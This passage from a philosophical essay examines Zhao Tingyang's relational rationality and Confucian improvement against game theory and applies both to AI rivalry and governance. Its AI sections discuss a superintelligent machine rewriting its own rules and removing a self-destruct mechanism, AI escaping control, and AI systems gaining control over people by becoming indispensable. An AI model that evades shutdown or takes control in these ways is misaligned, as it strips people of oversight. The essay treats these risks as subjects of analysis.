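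| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A should cooperate either way, and so should B. The prisoner's dilemma has become a game of common interest, in which both players rank the outcomes in the same order. Unlike in a stag hunt, neither has to trust the other to cooperate. Zhao's claim that each party's best strategy is to help the other is correct in this game, but only because the pool already exists.

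The split need not be equal, because with any fixed shares both players do best when the total is largest. But a player who received less than a sixth of the pool would get less than 1 from joint cooperation, which is worse than mutual defection in the original game. How rivals of unequal strength would agree on their shares is a separate problem.

The players also don't need to pool everything. Suppose each hands over 45% of their winnings to the other. A lone defector then keeps 2.75 and the cooperator gets 2.25. Cooperation is still the better choice whatever the other player does, and this holds for any share above 40%. Yet the players' interests no longer match completely, because each would rather be the lone defector than the lone cooperator. The condition that nobody gains unless everyone does is therefore stricter than solving the prisoner's dilemma requires.

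Pooling has two weaknesses of its own. It leads the players to the largest total, which is not always joint cooperation. If a lone defector won 7 instead of 5, each player would get 3.5 from the pool, more than the 3 from cooperating, so both would want one of them to defect. The total also leaves out anyone who is not in the pool. Two AI developers that shared all their profits would have less reason to race each other, but they might still agree to neglect a risk that fell mainly on the public. Zhao's answer would be to include everyone, which is the purpose of internalising the world, but this brings back the difficulty of satisfying every party at once.

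An institution can also stop people from gaining alone without helping anyone. It could fine A the full 5 that A would gain by moving from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 4, 4), and then destroy the money. Everyone would still have 4. Zhao wants shared prosperity, so he presumably has sharing in mind, but the "if and only if" condition does not distinguish an institution that spreads gains from one that prevents them.

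### Who ties the payoffs together?

A player who has defected and won 5 would prefer not to put it in the pool. Someone therefore has to create the pool and collect the winnings, and a promise to pay may not be enough. Müller's question about what would keep such cooperation stable applies here. Zhao's reply did more to rule out answers than to give one. He thought that political authority risks dictatorship and that altruists are too rare to support a stable social order. He did not trust markets or existing democracies either, because selfish crowds can be as dangerous as rulers.

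Zhao himself hoped for a world constitution produced by what he calls "smart democracy", in which people vote on what they want and committees of respected scientists and humanities scholars then approve or reject the result. Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts, who are often divided along political lines. Zhao admitted that nomination has no perfect solution and suggested relying on reputation, for instance by choosing leading scientists who have won major prizes. Even if this worked, it would only settle which rules to adopt, because the power to reject a proposal does not include the power to make a country give up half of what it has won.

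The Zhou system shows more practically how a centre could tie its members' interests together. According to Zhao's 2008 article, the Zhou centre managed resources that no single state should monopolise, including rivers that crossed borders, lakes, famous mountains and some minerals. He suggests that a modern equivalent would cover the oceans, outer space, oil and nuclear materials. The states also helped one another in emergencies and traded goods that others lacked, so each had something to lose if the system failed.

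Zhao also describes how this arrangement weakened. The late Zhou government rewarded states but did not punish them, and eventually it had no land left to grant to new lords. After that, it could not reward one state without taking from another. Likewise, if three parties are dividing a fixed total of 12 units, no new division benefits all of them, whether the current one is (4, 4, 4) or (12, 0, 0). Confucian improvement can therefore guide the parties only when the total can grow.

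### Is it a standard of justice?

Pfannkuche noticed that Zhao's book connects justice with Confucian improvement in a section defining the terms of a new tianxia. He objected that a Pareto improvement cannot be a standard of justice, because even slavery allows Pareto improvements. Suppose a slave owner has 9 and an enslaved person has 1. Better tools increase the harvest, and they now have 10 and 2. Both have gained, so the change is also a Confucian improvement, even though the slavery continues.

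Abolition shows the problem more clearly. Suppose it changes the payoffs of the owner and the enslaved person from (9, 1) to (6, 6). The total rises from 10 to 12, so the change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Zhao considers inferior. But the owner loses 3, so it is not a Confucian improvement. To meet Zhao's standard, the freed person or someone else would have to pay the owner more than 3. If the freed person paid 3.5, the owner would have 9.5 and the freed person 2.5. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Parliament set aside 20 million pounds to compensate the owners, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

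Zhao's standard does better when applied before anyone is enslaved. A move from (4, 4) to (9, 1) raises the total and passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, but the second person loses, so it is not a Confucian improvement. The standard rules out new exploitation, but once exploitation exists, it also rules out taking away the exploiter's gains. The result therefore depends on the starting point. Müller asked Zhao what baseline he would use to decide what counts as a benefit, and Zhao gave no specific one.

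Pfannkuche's other example was a capitalist who pursues his own goals by giving people jobs and incomes. The capitalist and his workers both gain, as in Confucius's saying, but Pfannkuche did not think this makes a capitalist society just. Someone who believes that a fair wage is whatever a worker freely accepts might disagree. Pfannkuche's objection to Zhao still holds, because Confucian improvement treats a wage that gives workers nearly all the benefit of their employment the same as one that gives them hardly any.

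He also asked how Zhao would prove the principle. As he understood it, Zhao wanted to help the weak because everyone's survival depends on balance, not for the sake of equality, and many different distributions could provide that balance. Zhao offered Müller a different argument: mutual safety comes first, so any gain for one must be a gain for all. That conclusion is too strong, because mutual safety requires that nobody be put in danger, and B and C are not obviously in more danger at (9, 4, 4) than they were before. They might fear a richer A, but then they should fear A at least as much at (10, 4.1, 4.1), which Zhao's standard allows.

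In 2008, Zhao claimed that only the harmony strategy could produce gains that were universally just and equally satisfying to everyone. His later reply to Pfannkuche was more modest. He agreed that Confucian improvement could not guarantee a completely just society, even if everyone gained, and maintained only that it was better than its rivals, Pareto improvement and Kaldor–Hicks efficiency. He guessed that Pfannkuche was thinking of equality, and said that philosophers had overloaded that concept with conflicting demands. But an objection about justice need not be a demand for equality, since a person can object to slavery without wanting everyone to have the same income.

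Yao Yang (2015), an economist at Peking University, makes a good case for modest standards in *作为一种分配正义原则的帕累托改进* ("Pareto improvement as a principle of distributive justice"). He argues that each grand theory of justice emphasises one human value, and that trying to put such a theory into practice often leads to ideological conflict. He prefers limited reforms that advance one or more values without damaging the rest. Used in this way, Confucian improvement would identify reforms that are easy to defend because nobody has a reason to oppose them, and it would not require proof that the starting point was just. But a reform that fails the test could still be right, as the abolition of slavery was.

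Zhao has other principles that would condemn slavery. He told the Berlin meeting that everyone receives all human rights at birth as a kind of advance payment, and loses a right by violating the same right of others. In the 2024 interview, he rewrote the golden rule so that how one may treat others depends on what they would object to, not on what one would dislike oneself. A slave owner breaks both principles, and neither makes an enslaved person's freedom depend on whether the owner gains from it. But to use them against slavery, Zhao would have to let them override the requirement that everyone gain.

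## Why Zhao and others think technological rivalry needs a relational answer

Most of Zhao's examples of his two principles come from trade, war and village life, but he has also written about AI, which he thinks makes a tianxia system more urgent. His main book on the subject is *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (Beijing: Commercial Press, 2022). Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* reviews it in English. Ding translated Zhao's long essay on the risks of superintelligence under the title *The Bostrom of China?*, which compares him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).

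### A machine that can rewrite its own rules

The book is about "Super Artificial Intelligence", by which Zhao means a system that is more capable than general AI and conscious of itself. Zhao thinks present systems are still Turing machines, devices that follow fixed rules step by step, and that they cannot reflect on themselves or deal with the infinite. A machine with a will of its own could change its programs and society's norms to suit its needs. That could put human existence at risk, a prospect Zhao calls "de-existence".

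According to Zhou, Zhao thinks a machine that could reflect on itself could make new rules. If it also invented its own universal language, equivalent to human language, it could reinterpret and rebuild every existing program in that language. Zhao claimed in Berlin that the word "not" gave people choices by letting them imagine alternatives, and by that reasoning a machine that could say no to its instructions would have choices too.

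The account relies too heavily on self-consciousness. A system with no awareness could do serious damage while pursuing a goal its designers gave it, and it might even rewrite parts of its own code to reach that goal. Developers who believed the danger begins with self-awareness would feel free to neglect safety until a machine became self-aware, and they have no agreed way to tell when that has happened.

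### From self-destruction to tianxia

Zhao wants Super AI to contain self-destruct mechanisms that protect human existence. But he also describes it as able to rewrite all its programs, so it could remove a self-destruct program. The mechanism would have to be somewhere the machine could not reach, such as a power supply that only people control.

Every such machine would also need one. A developer that left it out would save work and could offer customers a system that nobody could destroy by mistake. If every developer reasons like this, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. This argument is a reconstruction, but it would explain why Zhao turns to politics in the same chapter. Zhou reports Zhao's view that the world needs a tianxia system to control capital and power, and that only such a system can manage the risks of technology. Zhou suggests it could use global authority to limit high-risk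 behaviour.

As Zhao and colleagues record, Zhao had argued in Berlin that existing institutions are not enough, because technology keeps advancing while political order lags behind. He does not count the United Nations as the higher layer he wants, because its power is not above that of nation states. He cited the internet as a warning. People once expected it to become a free and democratic virtual society, but it repeated and even amplified prejudice, rumour and hatred, and left people's privacy open to intrusion at any time.

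In the same answer he listed AI among the material preconditions of tianxia, along with the internet, quantum technology, controlled nuclear fusion and a global currency. He chose them because they change the whole world, not just one country or region. He therefore thinks tianxia needs AI, though he also fears that AI could serve a new despotism.

If tianxia cannot exist without advanced AI, and only tianxia can manage the risks of advanced AI, then people will face those risks before they have a way to manage them. Zhao could reply that today's AI is advanced enough to support a world system, which could be in place before Super AI arrives. But people would have to build a new world order faster than companies build new models, and Zhao himself says that politics is slower than technology.

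Zhao's "smart democracy" gives some idea of how a tianxia system might decide which technology to allow. He adapted it from a voting scheme that the statesman Jizi proposed to the Zhou, but which nobody ever put into practice. The ruler, the ministers and the people each had one vote, as did two forms of divination, which people then trusted much as they now trust science. If both divinations opposed a plan, it could not go ahead even if all the human votes favoured it. If only one opposed it, the plan was acceptable for controllable domestic matters but not for risky ventures abroad. Zhao replaces the divinations with his committees of scientists and humanities scholars.

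Under Jizi's rules, which Zhao does not himself apply to AI, an AI project would stop if both committees rejected it. If they disagreed, developers could continue it only under containment. This second rule would be hard to enforce, because people can copy software across borders and a system built in one country can cause harm in another. It would also need experts who could tell in advance which projects were dangerous.

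### Hershock on diversity

Other writers also argue that AI rivals should change their relationship instead of trying to win. Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Hawaii, cites Zhao once, in passing, as evidence of Chinese interest in a politics beyond sovereign states, but he does not use relational rationality or Confucian improvement.

In *Beyond Digital Competition*, Hershock objects to treating American and Chinese competition over AI as an endgame. He thinks it could end in two ways, both bad. In "checkmate", one side wins and imposes its rules for digital technology on everyone. In "stalemate", the world splits into separate digital systems, each learning only from its own data and values. This split would also limit what AI can do for people. Health researchers, for example, could not combine data to track a new disease.

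Hershock's alternative depends on a distinction between variety and diversity. A zoo has variety because it contains many species, though they make no difference to one another, while an ecosystem has diversity because its species differ in ways that help sustain the whole. He wants national systems for governing AI to be like the species in an ecosystem. He also borrows James Carse's contrast between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play to keep everyone playing and to improve the quality of play.

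Hershock's view is close to Zhao's. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that the best possible world would contain the richest set of things that can exist together, an idea he took from Leibniz. Hershock thinks a perfect society would have no place for error or hope, and Zhao thinks perfect things are fragile because they have no room to adapt. Both also believe that relationships shape the parties to them. Hershock warns that a race would change the rivals as well as the balance between them, by exaggerating their differences.

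Zhao wants a world constitution above the states, whereas Hershock begins with individuals. Hershock proposes three human data rights: to keep the data one generates, to control the purposes for which others use it, and to deposit it wherever one likes. People would place their data in cooperatives, which would decide which algorithms could examine it. The algorithms would be brought to the data, which would stay in place. Zhao thinks that duties come before rights, and that rights alone cannot support a good society.

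Hershock admits that his proposal may be naive. It also deals with only part of the problem. Control over personal data would limit surveillance and manipulation, but a developer could respect all three rights and still release a model without testing it properly.

### Cai on symbiotic rivalry

The American political scientist Graham Allison popularised the idea of the "Thucydides trap", in which a rising power frightens an established one and the fear tends to lead to war. Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?") that AI makes the trap both more dangerous and less inevitable.

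The AI race is more dangerous than the Cold War arms race partly because the rivals cannot measure each other's strength. The Cold War rivals could count warheads, but nobody can reliably judge from outside what a model can do. Advances in civilian AI can also have military uses, so even harmless progress looks threatening. American limits on chip exports lead China to develop its own chips, which makes the United States more anxious.

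Cai sees three forms of "symbiosis" that work against this. The first is economic. American firms design the leading chips, a Dutch company makes the essential machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce the chips, and China provides a huge market. The second is shared danger, since neither country can protect itself alone from AI that escapes control. The third is the international community of researchers and programmers, who keep sharing code and papers when their governments are at odds. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争), in which the two sides continue to compete but neither can destroy the system they both depend on without harming itself.

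Cai draws on Chinese scholars of international symbiosis, such as Su Changhe and Jin Yingzhong, and not on Zhao. But Cai fills a gap in Zhao's case for coexistence by giving reasons why two particular rivals, China and the United States, need each other. Cai mainly describes incentives that already exist, while Zhao prescribes a way of reasoning that rivals have yet to adopt.

The United States and China depend on each other, but not equally. Cai cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve report that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at about 14%. In discussing Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on "weaponised interdependence", Cai acknowledges that a country with a large share of something its rival needs can use it as a weapon. Cai also advises China to develop its own chips and models so that it depends less on others. This makes sense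 for China alone, but it would weaken the economic ties that are supposed to restrain both countries. If the United States does the same, each will have less to lose from a conflict. The symbiosis Cai describes therefore needs something like relational rationality to preserve it, because each side has a reason to escape it.

### Living with a new species

David Daokui Li and Shuyu Wu, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, propose cooperation on a much larger scale in *A Grand Global Collaboration*. They argue that AI is a new species and that AI systems which interact with one another are beginning to form a society. Li and Wu expect this society to gain control over people mainly by becoming indispensable. It would run power grids and other infrastructure, take over decisions that people make too slowly, and filter the information people use to form opinions.

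Zhao and others describe the race in terms that fit the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer releases an "expansionary" AI, built to win as many users and as much influence as possible, the others have to follow, whatever the consequences for everyone. Zhao and others therefore want countries to negotiate a "Grand AI Constitution" that sets minimum safety requirements and bans the most dangerous kinds of development. They say it needs genuine enforcement but do not say who would enforce it. They also propose a regular "Human-AI Grand Convention", where people would negotiate with AI as an equal.

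Li and Wu mention neither Zhao nor tianxia. Unlike Zhao, who thinks that present systems lack subjectivity, they believe that AI is already conscious, because chatbots pursue objectives such as keeping users engaged or avoiding harm. This argument is weak, because a thermostat, like a chatbot, acts on an objective that its makers chose.

If a machine does become conscious, Li and Wu would extend coexistence to it, while Zhao would make sure that people could destroy it. Zhao's position fits awkwardly with his aim of minimising mutual hostility, because a self-aware machine that knew people could destroy it would have reason to fear them. His view that morality exists only where everyone is weak might justify the position. He put this view forward in Berlin while discussing Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, about a universe of alien civilisations without morality. A superintelligent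 machine would not be weak, so on this view people could not rely on it to return their restraint.

Li and Wu contrast a Western philosophy of conquest with a classical Chinese philosophy of coexistence, and suggest that the philosophy of conquest drives the AI race. Chinese history does not fit this contrast neatly. Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, reminded the Berlin meeting that the states under the later Zhou fought countless wars. Zhao himself said there that modern China has absorbed so much Western culture that it is no longer Europe's opposite.

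### The problem of companies

Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at the Technical University of Dortmund, noticed that Zhao's book on tianxia often criticises the rise of technological power but never mentions companies. He told the meeting that more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economic entities are companies, and that no other institution pursues self-interest under competition so perfectly. He asked whether companies would resist a tianxia system or could help bring it about, and where they would fit in Zhao's order, which consists of the world, states and families.

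Zhao called this an especially important question and admitted that he had not studied companies. He guessed that elements of capitalism and socialism would both survive and might combine in a mixed civilisation. The gap matters for AI because companies build most of the leading systems. Cai describes the largest technology firms as almost sovereign, since they write rules, decide what information people see and can cut off services that governments rely on. Cai thinks states now compete alongside their companies. In 2025, for example, the US Army signed a contract worth up to 10 billion dollars with Palantir, a data-analysis company.

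Relational rationality seems to suit companies less well than states. States race largely because they fear one another, so a less hostile relationship could remove part of the cause. Two companies may race without any hostility, because each needs customers and investors that the other could win. Hershock's proposal to move competition from between countries to within them has a similar weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and could keep racing.

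Confucian improvement raises a different difficulty. Suppose two AI companies each earn a profit of 5 and their customers gain 10. One company then releases a better model, which raises its profit to 8 and customers' gain to 14 but cuts its rival's profit to 3. The total rises from 20 to 25. Zhao's definition concerns people, not companies, but the rival's owners and workers are people. Under his standard, this ordinary business success would therefore not count as an improvement unless the winner compensated the loser. The example is a reconstruction, and Zhao might prefer to judge a whole market over many years, in which most people could gain. Even then, some companies would fail and some of their workers would be worse off.

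Tianxia could leave companies under the control of states. Governments can already overrule companies. Since 2022, as Cai notes, the United States has stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has made less powerful versions for that market. The United States did this to gain an advantage over a rival, but governments that trusted each other could use the same power to enforce safety rules. A government would find it harder to use that power against a company it depended on for defence.

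The other possibility is to make companies members of the system. If Confucian improvement applied to them, a company that profited from a dangerous technology could veto any restriction that reduced its profits, or demand that the public compensate it for accepting one, as the freed person had to compensate a slave owner.

By 2022, Zhao was saying that a tianxia system should control capital, which goes further than his answer to Neuhäuser. That system would need more power than the largest companies and the governments that support them. An authority strong enough to inspect every advanced AI project and stop the dangerous ones would also be well placed to use AI for the despotism that Zhao fears. He hopes to avoid this by having no ruler and giving experts a veto, but the experts would still need inspectors who could enter a company's buildings and switch off its machines.

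## The objection that game theory already explains cooperation

Zhao presents relational rationality as something economists and game theorists are missing. T.wai (2017), a research institute in Turin, reported on a panel where one speaker called it an alternative to the individual rationality of rational choice theory, the general account of decision-making behind game theory. The speaker objected that individually rational choices get in the way of a collectively rational one. Game theorists would agree that this sometimes happens, but they have spent decades working out when self-interested players cooperate anyway. Other theorists have proposed new ways of reasoning for cases where self-interest doesn't lead to cooperation. If these theories together already do what Zhao wants relational rationality to do, then it adds no new idea.

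### Two questions from Berlin

According to Zhao and colleagues, Pfannkuche made this objection in Berlin by pointing to a tension in Zhao's book. Zhao doubts that people who maximise their own interest can build trust or reach a stable agreement. Yet he also accepts that players eventually run out of clever strategies and settle into an equilibrium, so they can have stability without trust. Pfannkuche asked why self-interest could not produce trust as well. If other people cooperate only with those who follow basic rules, following them is in one's own interest. He thought a society that centred its education on this theory could run on individual rationality alone.

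Gosepath's challenge was friendlier. He read Zhao as saying that people act irrationally if they calculate their own gain and forget that the people they affect will respond, so a rational person considers everyone's interests from the start. Gosepath called this an important insight and said that it fits a broad version of rational choice theory. Zhao treats life as a series of repeated games, and in repeated games individual rationality can lead to collectively good results.

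Gosepath then asked whose standpoint the relational reasoner takes. It could be that of an individual who anticipates other people's reactions, or that of a group member who asks what the group as a whole should do. The answer matters because game theorists and philosophers have developed both.

Zhao has to show that relational rationality is rational. He cannot answer the objection by saying that rivals ought to cooperate because it is right. He told Robin Celikates, another philosopher at the Berlin meeting, that his three constitutional concepts are political, draw partly on economics and do not depend on ethical demands at all.

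### Cooperation from self-interest alone

Two players who meet for ten rounds and retaliate against cheating can do well by cooperating, but only if they do not know which round is the last. The general result depends on δ (delta), the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the player is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

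Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who cheats now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). This simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. A cheat gains 2 in this round and loses 2 in every later round, and the losses at least equal the gain if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. Waiting to cheat later does not help, because the same comparison applies in every round. The threat is also believable, because once cooperation has broken down, each player expects the other to defect, and defecting is the best reply.

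Game theory can explain cooperation without assuming that either player cares about the other. Zhao's warning that people must let others live or suffer unbearable retaliation is an informal version of this argument, so game theorists had already made that point.

The argument has a gap, however. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Take δ = 0.75 and let each player choose between constant defection and cooperation backed by permanent retaliation:

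| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | B cooperates and retaliates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates and retaliates** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. Repetition has removed the temptation to cheat a cooperator, but each player still needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. That confidence has to be at least 20% at δ = 0.75 and 50% at δ = 0.6. At exactly δ = 0.5, each player has to be certain.

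Patient players can also sustain many different arrangements, some of them unfair. A could cooperate in every round while B defects in every third one. A would then average 2 per round and B about 3.67, and both would still do better than the 1 they would get if both always defected. The general result, called the folk theorem, shows which arrangements can last, but not how two hostile players would move to a better one. The players must also be able to detect cheating in time and punish it, which would be hard for rival AI developers.

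### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier, the philosopher whom Pfannkuche cited, wanted to show that cooperation is rational even in a single round. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he contrasts himself with Rawls, who used principles of rational choice to build a theory of justice. Gauthier wanted to make moral theory part of rational choice theory. He gives the full theory in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

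Gauthier asks which of two kinds of people does better. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes the choice that is best for them given what others do, so they defect in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate, as long as this leaves everyone involved better off than if nobody cooperated, and defects against the rest.

If everyone can see what everyone else is like, constrained maximisers do better. Two of them cooperate and get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets only 1 from anybody, because no constrained maximiser will cooperate with someone they know to be a cheat. Being trustworthy is an advantage because it makes other people willing to deal with you.

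Real people are harder to read. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but not perfectly. Suppose constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the cheat fools them with probability *q* and gets 5 while they get 0. Otherwise both defect. With the payoffs in the table, the average results are:

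- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/2*r*. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. If only a tenth are, the threshold rises to 6.5. Even a visibly trustworthy character gains a person nothing if there is nobody to cooperate with.

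Maarten Franssen bases an objection on this in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994). He first improves Gauthier's model by adding cases in which one constrained maximiser exploits another by accident. He then argues that the model works only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Those people do not choose their characters rationally, so the newcomer can treat their behaviour as fixed. If everybody chooses at the same time, the best character for each depends on what the others choose. A population of only cheats is stable, and so is one of only constrained maximisers who recognise each other well enough, so Gauthier's argument, like repetition, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

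Another objection is that people gain most by appearing constrained without being so, so cheats will work at looking honest. Gauthier's argument requires honest people to get better at spotting cheats at least as fast as cheats get better at deceiving them.

Philosophers have objected most strongly to Gauthier's account of the moment of choice. Once a constrained maximiser has convinced the other player to cooperate, cheating would still bring 5 instead of 3, so why should a rational person not cheat? Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Threats seem to be a counterexample. A country may benefit from being disposed to destroy any attacker, even if doing so would destroy the country too, since nobody would then attack it. But few people would conclude that it is rational to carry out the threat after an attack.

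In 1993 Gauthier himself stopped defending the theory in *Morals by Agreement*, although he still hoped to ground morality in agreement between rational people. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his essay collection *Rational Deliberation* quotes his late view that the orthodox maximising theory is "mistaken" and should give way to one "based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation". On the orthodox view, social institutions exist to change people's payoffs so that self-interest leads to better outcomes. But *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* argues that rational people should carry out an agreed outcome rather than look for the best reply to what others are doing, with a social contract setting the terms where the market's invisible hand fails to.

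Pfannkuche relied on Gauthier to show that individual rationality is enough for cooperation, but Gauthier later decided that maximising is not enough. This weakens Pfannkuche's case against Zhao. It also weakens Zhao's claim to originality, since Gauthier reached a similar diagnosis from within rational choice theory.

### Theories that change the question

Several other theorists have kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and changed how the players reason about them. Their theories are closer to Zhao's than explanations based on repetition or reputation are.

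The economist John Roemer starts from how players compare their options. In a Nash equilibrium, each player asks which action would be best if the others kept doing what they are doing. A *Kantian optimiser* asks which action would be best if everyone took it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that action is cooperating, which gives each player 3 instead of 1. In the stag hunt, it is hunting stag, which gives each player 4 instead of 3.

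Roemer's method also works when people choose how much to do. Suppose two people fish in the same lake for *x* and *y* hours, and each catches 12 − *x* − *y* fish per hour. If each makes the best reply to the other, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16 fish. A Kantian optimiser chooses the number of hours that would be best if both fished for that long. That number is 3, and if both choose it, each catches 18 fish.

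Zhao's imitation test sorts strategies into those that survive copying and those that do not, whereas Roemer ranks them and picks the best. In the example, fishing for 4 hours still brings a good catch when everyone does it, so it passes Zhao's test as he states it, just as hunting hare does. Adopting Roemer's rule could repair Zhao's test, but would also make it the same as Roemer's.

Zhao's argument also has the advantage of assuming less about people's motives than Roemer's does. Zhao imagines that other players really will copy a successful strategy, so a selfish player has a reason to care what happens when they do. Roemer's optimiser asks what would happen if everyone acted alike, without expecting their own choice to cause anyone else's. Someone who only wants to maximise their own payoff has no reason to ask this, so Roemer has to suppose that people are willing to think this way,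 usually because they trust others to do the same. But when the copying takes time, Zhao's argument becomes the one about repeated games, with the same condition on δ.

#### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull combine the two ways of thinking. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person who is partly selfish and partly concerned with doing what would be right if everyone did it. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. A *Homo moralis* maximises

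(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

where κ (kappa) is the weight on morality. The first part is the payoff the person expects in reality, and the second is what they would get if the other player did the same. With κ = 0 the person is purely selfish. With κ = 1 they ignore what the other player is actually doing.

In the prisoner's dilemma table, suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3, because both parts of the formula give 3. Defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, where κ is the weight the player puts on morality. Cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches 1/2. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so a κ of 1/3 is enough. A player who puts more than half the weight on morality will therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

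The threshold of 1/2 applies when players must choose one action or the other. If they can also cooperate with some probability, as Alger and Weibull allow, cooperation increases gradually with κ. Nobody cooperates until κ exceeds 1/4, each player cooperates two thirds of the time when κ is 1/2, and everyone always cooperates once κ reaches 2/3.

The stag hunt needs a higher weight, because two people who expect each other to hunt hare will keep doing so until κ reaches 3/4. A moral motive can therefore remove the temptation to cheat more easily than it can remove mistrust.

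Alger and Weibull also ask which values evolution would favour in a large population where nobody can see other people's values. Their answer depends on *assortativity*, which measures how much more likely people are to meet others of their own type than they would be by chance. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1/2 for siblings, who share many inherited traits. The stable weight on morality equals the assortativity, because a rare newcomer in an assortative population often meets others of its own type and so experiences the effects of its own behaviour.

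This is a more exact version of what Zhao tried to show with his imitating players. He concluded that only a strategy everyone could copy would last. Alger and Weibull show that selfishness also lasts if people meet at random, because a cheat is no more likely than anyone else to run into other cheats. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to their result and a way to repair it, and reports that if players can reach equilibria in which they randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The models describe large populations in which successful types spread, and two governments or five AI companies are not such a population.

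A full Homo moralis (κ = 1) would also be an odd model for relational rationality, because it cooperates with everyone, however the two players get on, and scores 0 every time against a known cheat. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that people need a conditional kind of reason, unlike Kant's. He proposed a "relational categorical imperative" alongside Kant's, with the same "if and only if" form that he gives to Confucian improvement. Under Zhao's rule, people owe others what those others owe them in return, which is closer to Gauthier than to Kant.

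#### Team reasoning

The group standpoint in Gosepath's question is the subject of the theory of *team reasoning*, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed and the philosopher Natalie Gold has extended. Their favourite example is Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low without talking. Each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ.

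High looks obviously right, but it is hard to derive from individual rationality. A player should choose High if the other is likely to choose it. Both players reason this way, so neither has a reason to choose High that doesn't depend on what the other will do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", sees that it is best for both to choose High, and so chooses High.

Philosophers disagree about whether players need a new kind of rationality to coordinate. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden recalls that Gauthier argued in 1975, against the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher D. H. Hodgson, that ordinary individual reasoning was enough. Sugden finds that Gauthier's later constrained maximisation has a good deal in common with Schelling's and Hodgson's views.

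Team reasoning handles the stag hunt as it handles Hi-Lo if both hunters think as a team. Bacharach allowed for doubt about whether they do. Suppose each hunter thinks as a team member with probability *w*, and otherwise hunts hare. If team members hunt stag, the pair's total is 8 when both think as a team, 3 when only one does and 6 when neither does. On average this beats the 6 they get from hunting hare only if *w* is more than 3/4, the same threshold that an individual hunter faces. So even a hunter who thinks as a team member still has to judge how likely the other is to do the same.

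The table compares these ways of reasoning with the imitation test. The entries for the two games follow from the payoffs used here.

| Way of reasoning | What the player asks | One-round prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation test | Does this still pay when everyone copies it? | Cooperation passes | Both choices pass |
| Constrained maximisation | Will this person cooperate if I do? | Cooperate if so | Hunt stag if so |
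| Kantian optimisation | What would be best if we all did it? | Cooperate | Hunt stag |
| Homo moralis | What is best for me, and what if we all did it? | Cooperate if κ is at least 1/2 | Hunt stag whatever the other does if κ is at least 3/4 |
| Team reasoning | What should we do? | Cooperate | Hunt stag if the other is at least 75% likely to think as a team |

### Measuring these motives

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023), Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger tested whether people actually reason in this way. They had 136 people each play 18 two-player games for money in a laboratory at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other responded. Six were trust games, where the first player can risk money on the second player's willingness to share it. Six were ultimatum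 games, where the first player proposes a division and the second can refuse it, usually at a cost to both.

All participants said what they would do in both roles and what they thought others would do. The researchers paid them for their actions in one randomly chosen game and for the accuracy of their guesses in another. Earnings averaged 18.80 euros.

The guesses were essential to the design. In a trust game, for example, both players might get 30 if the first player stays out. If the first player takes the risk, the second can share, so that both get 50, or keep most of the money, which leaves 90 for the second player and 10 for the first. If the shared amount rises from 50 to 70, a first player who is sure that the other will keep the money has no reason to change their mind, even if they care a lot about fairness. A player with a Kantian motive may change their mind, because they also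 consider what would happen if the other player behaved as they themselves would.

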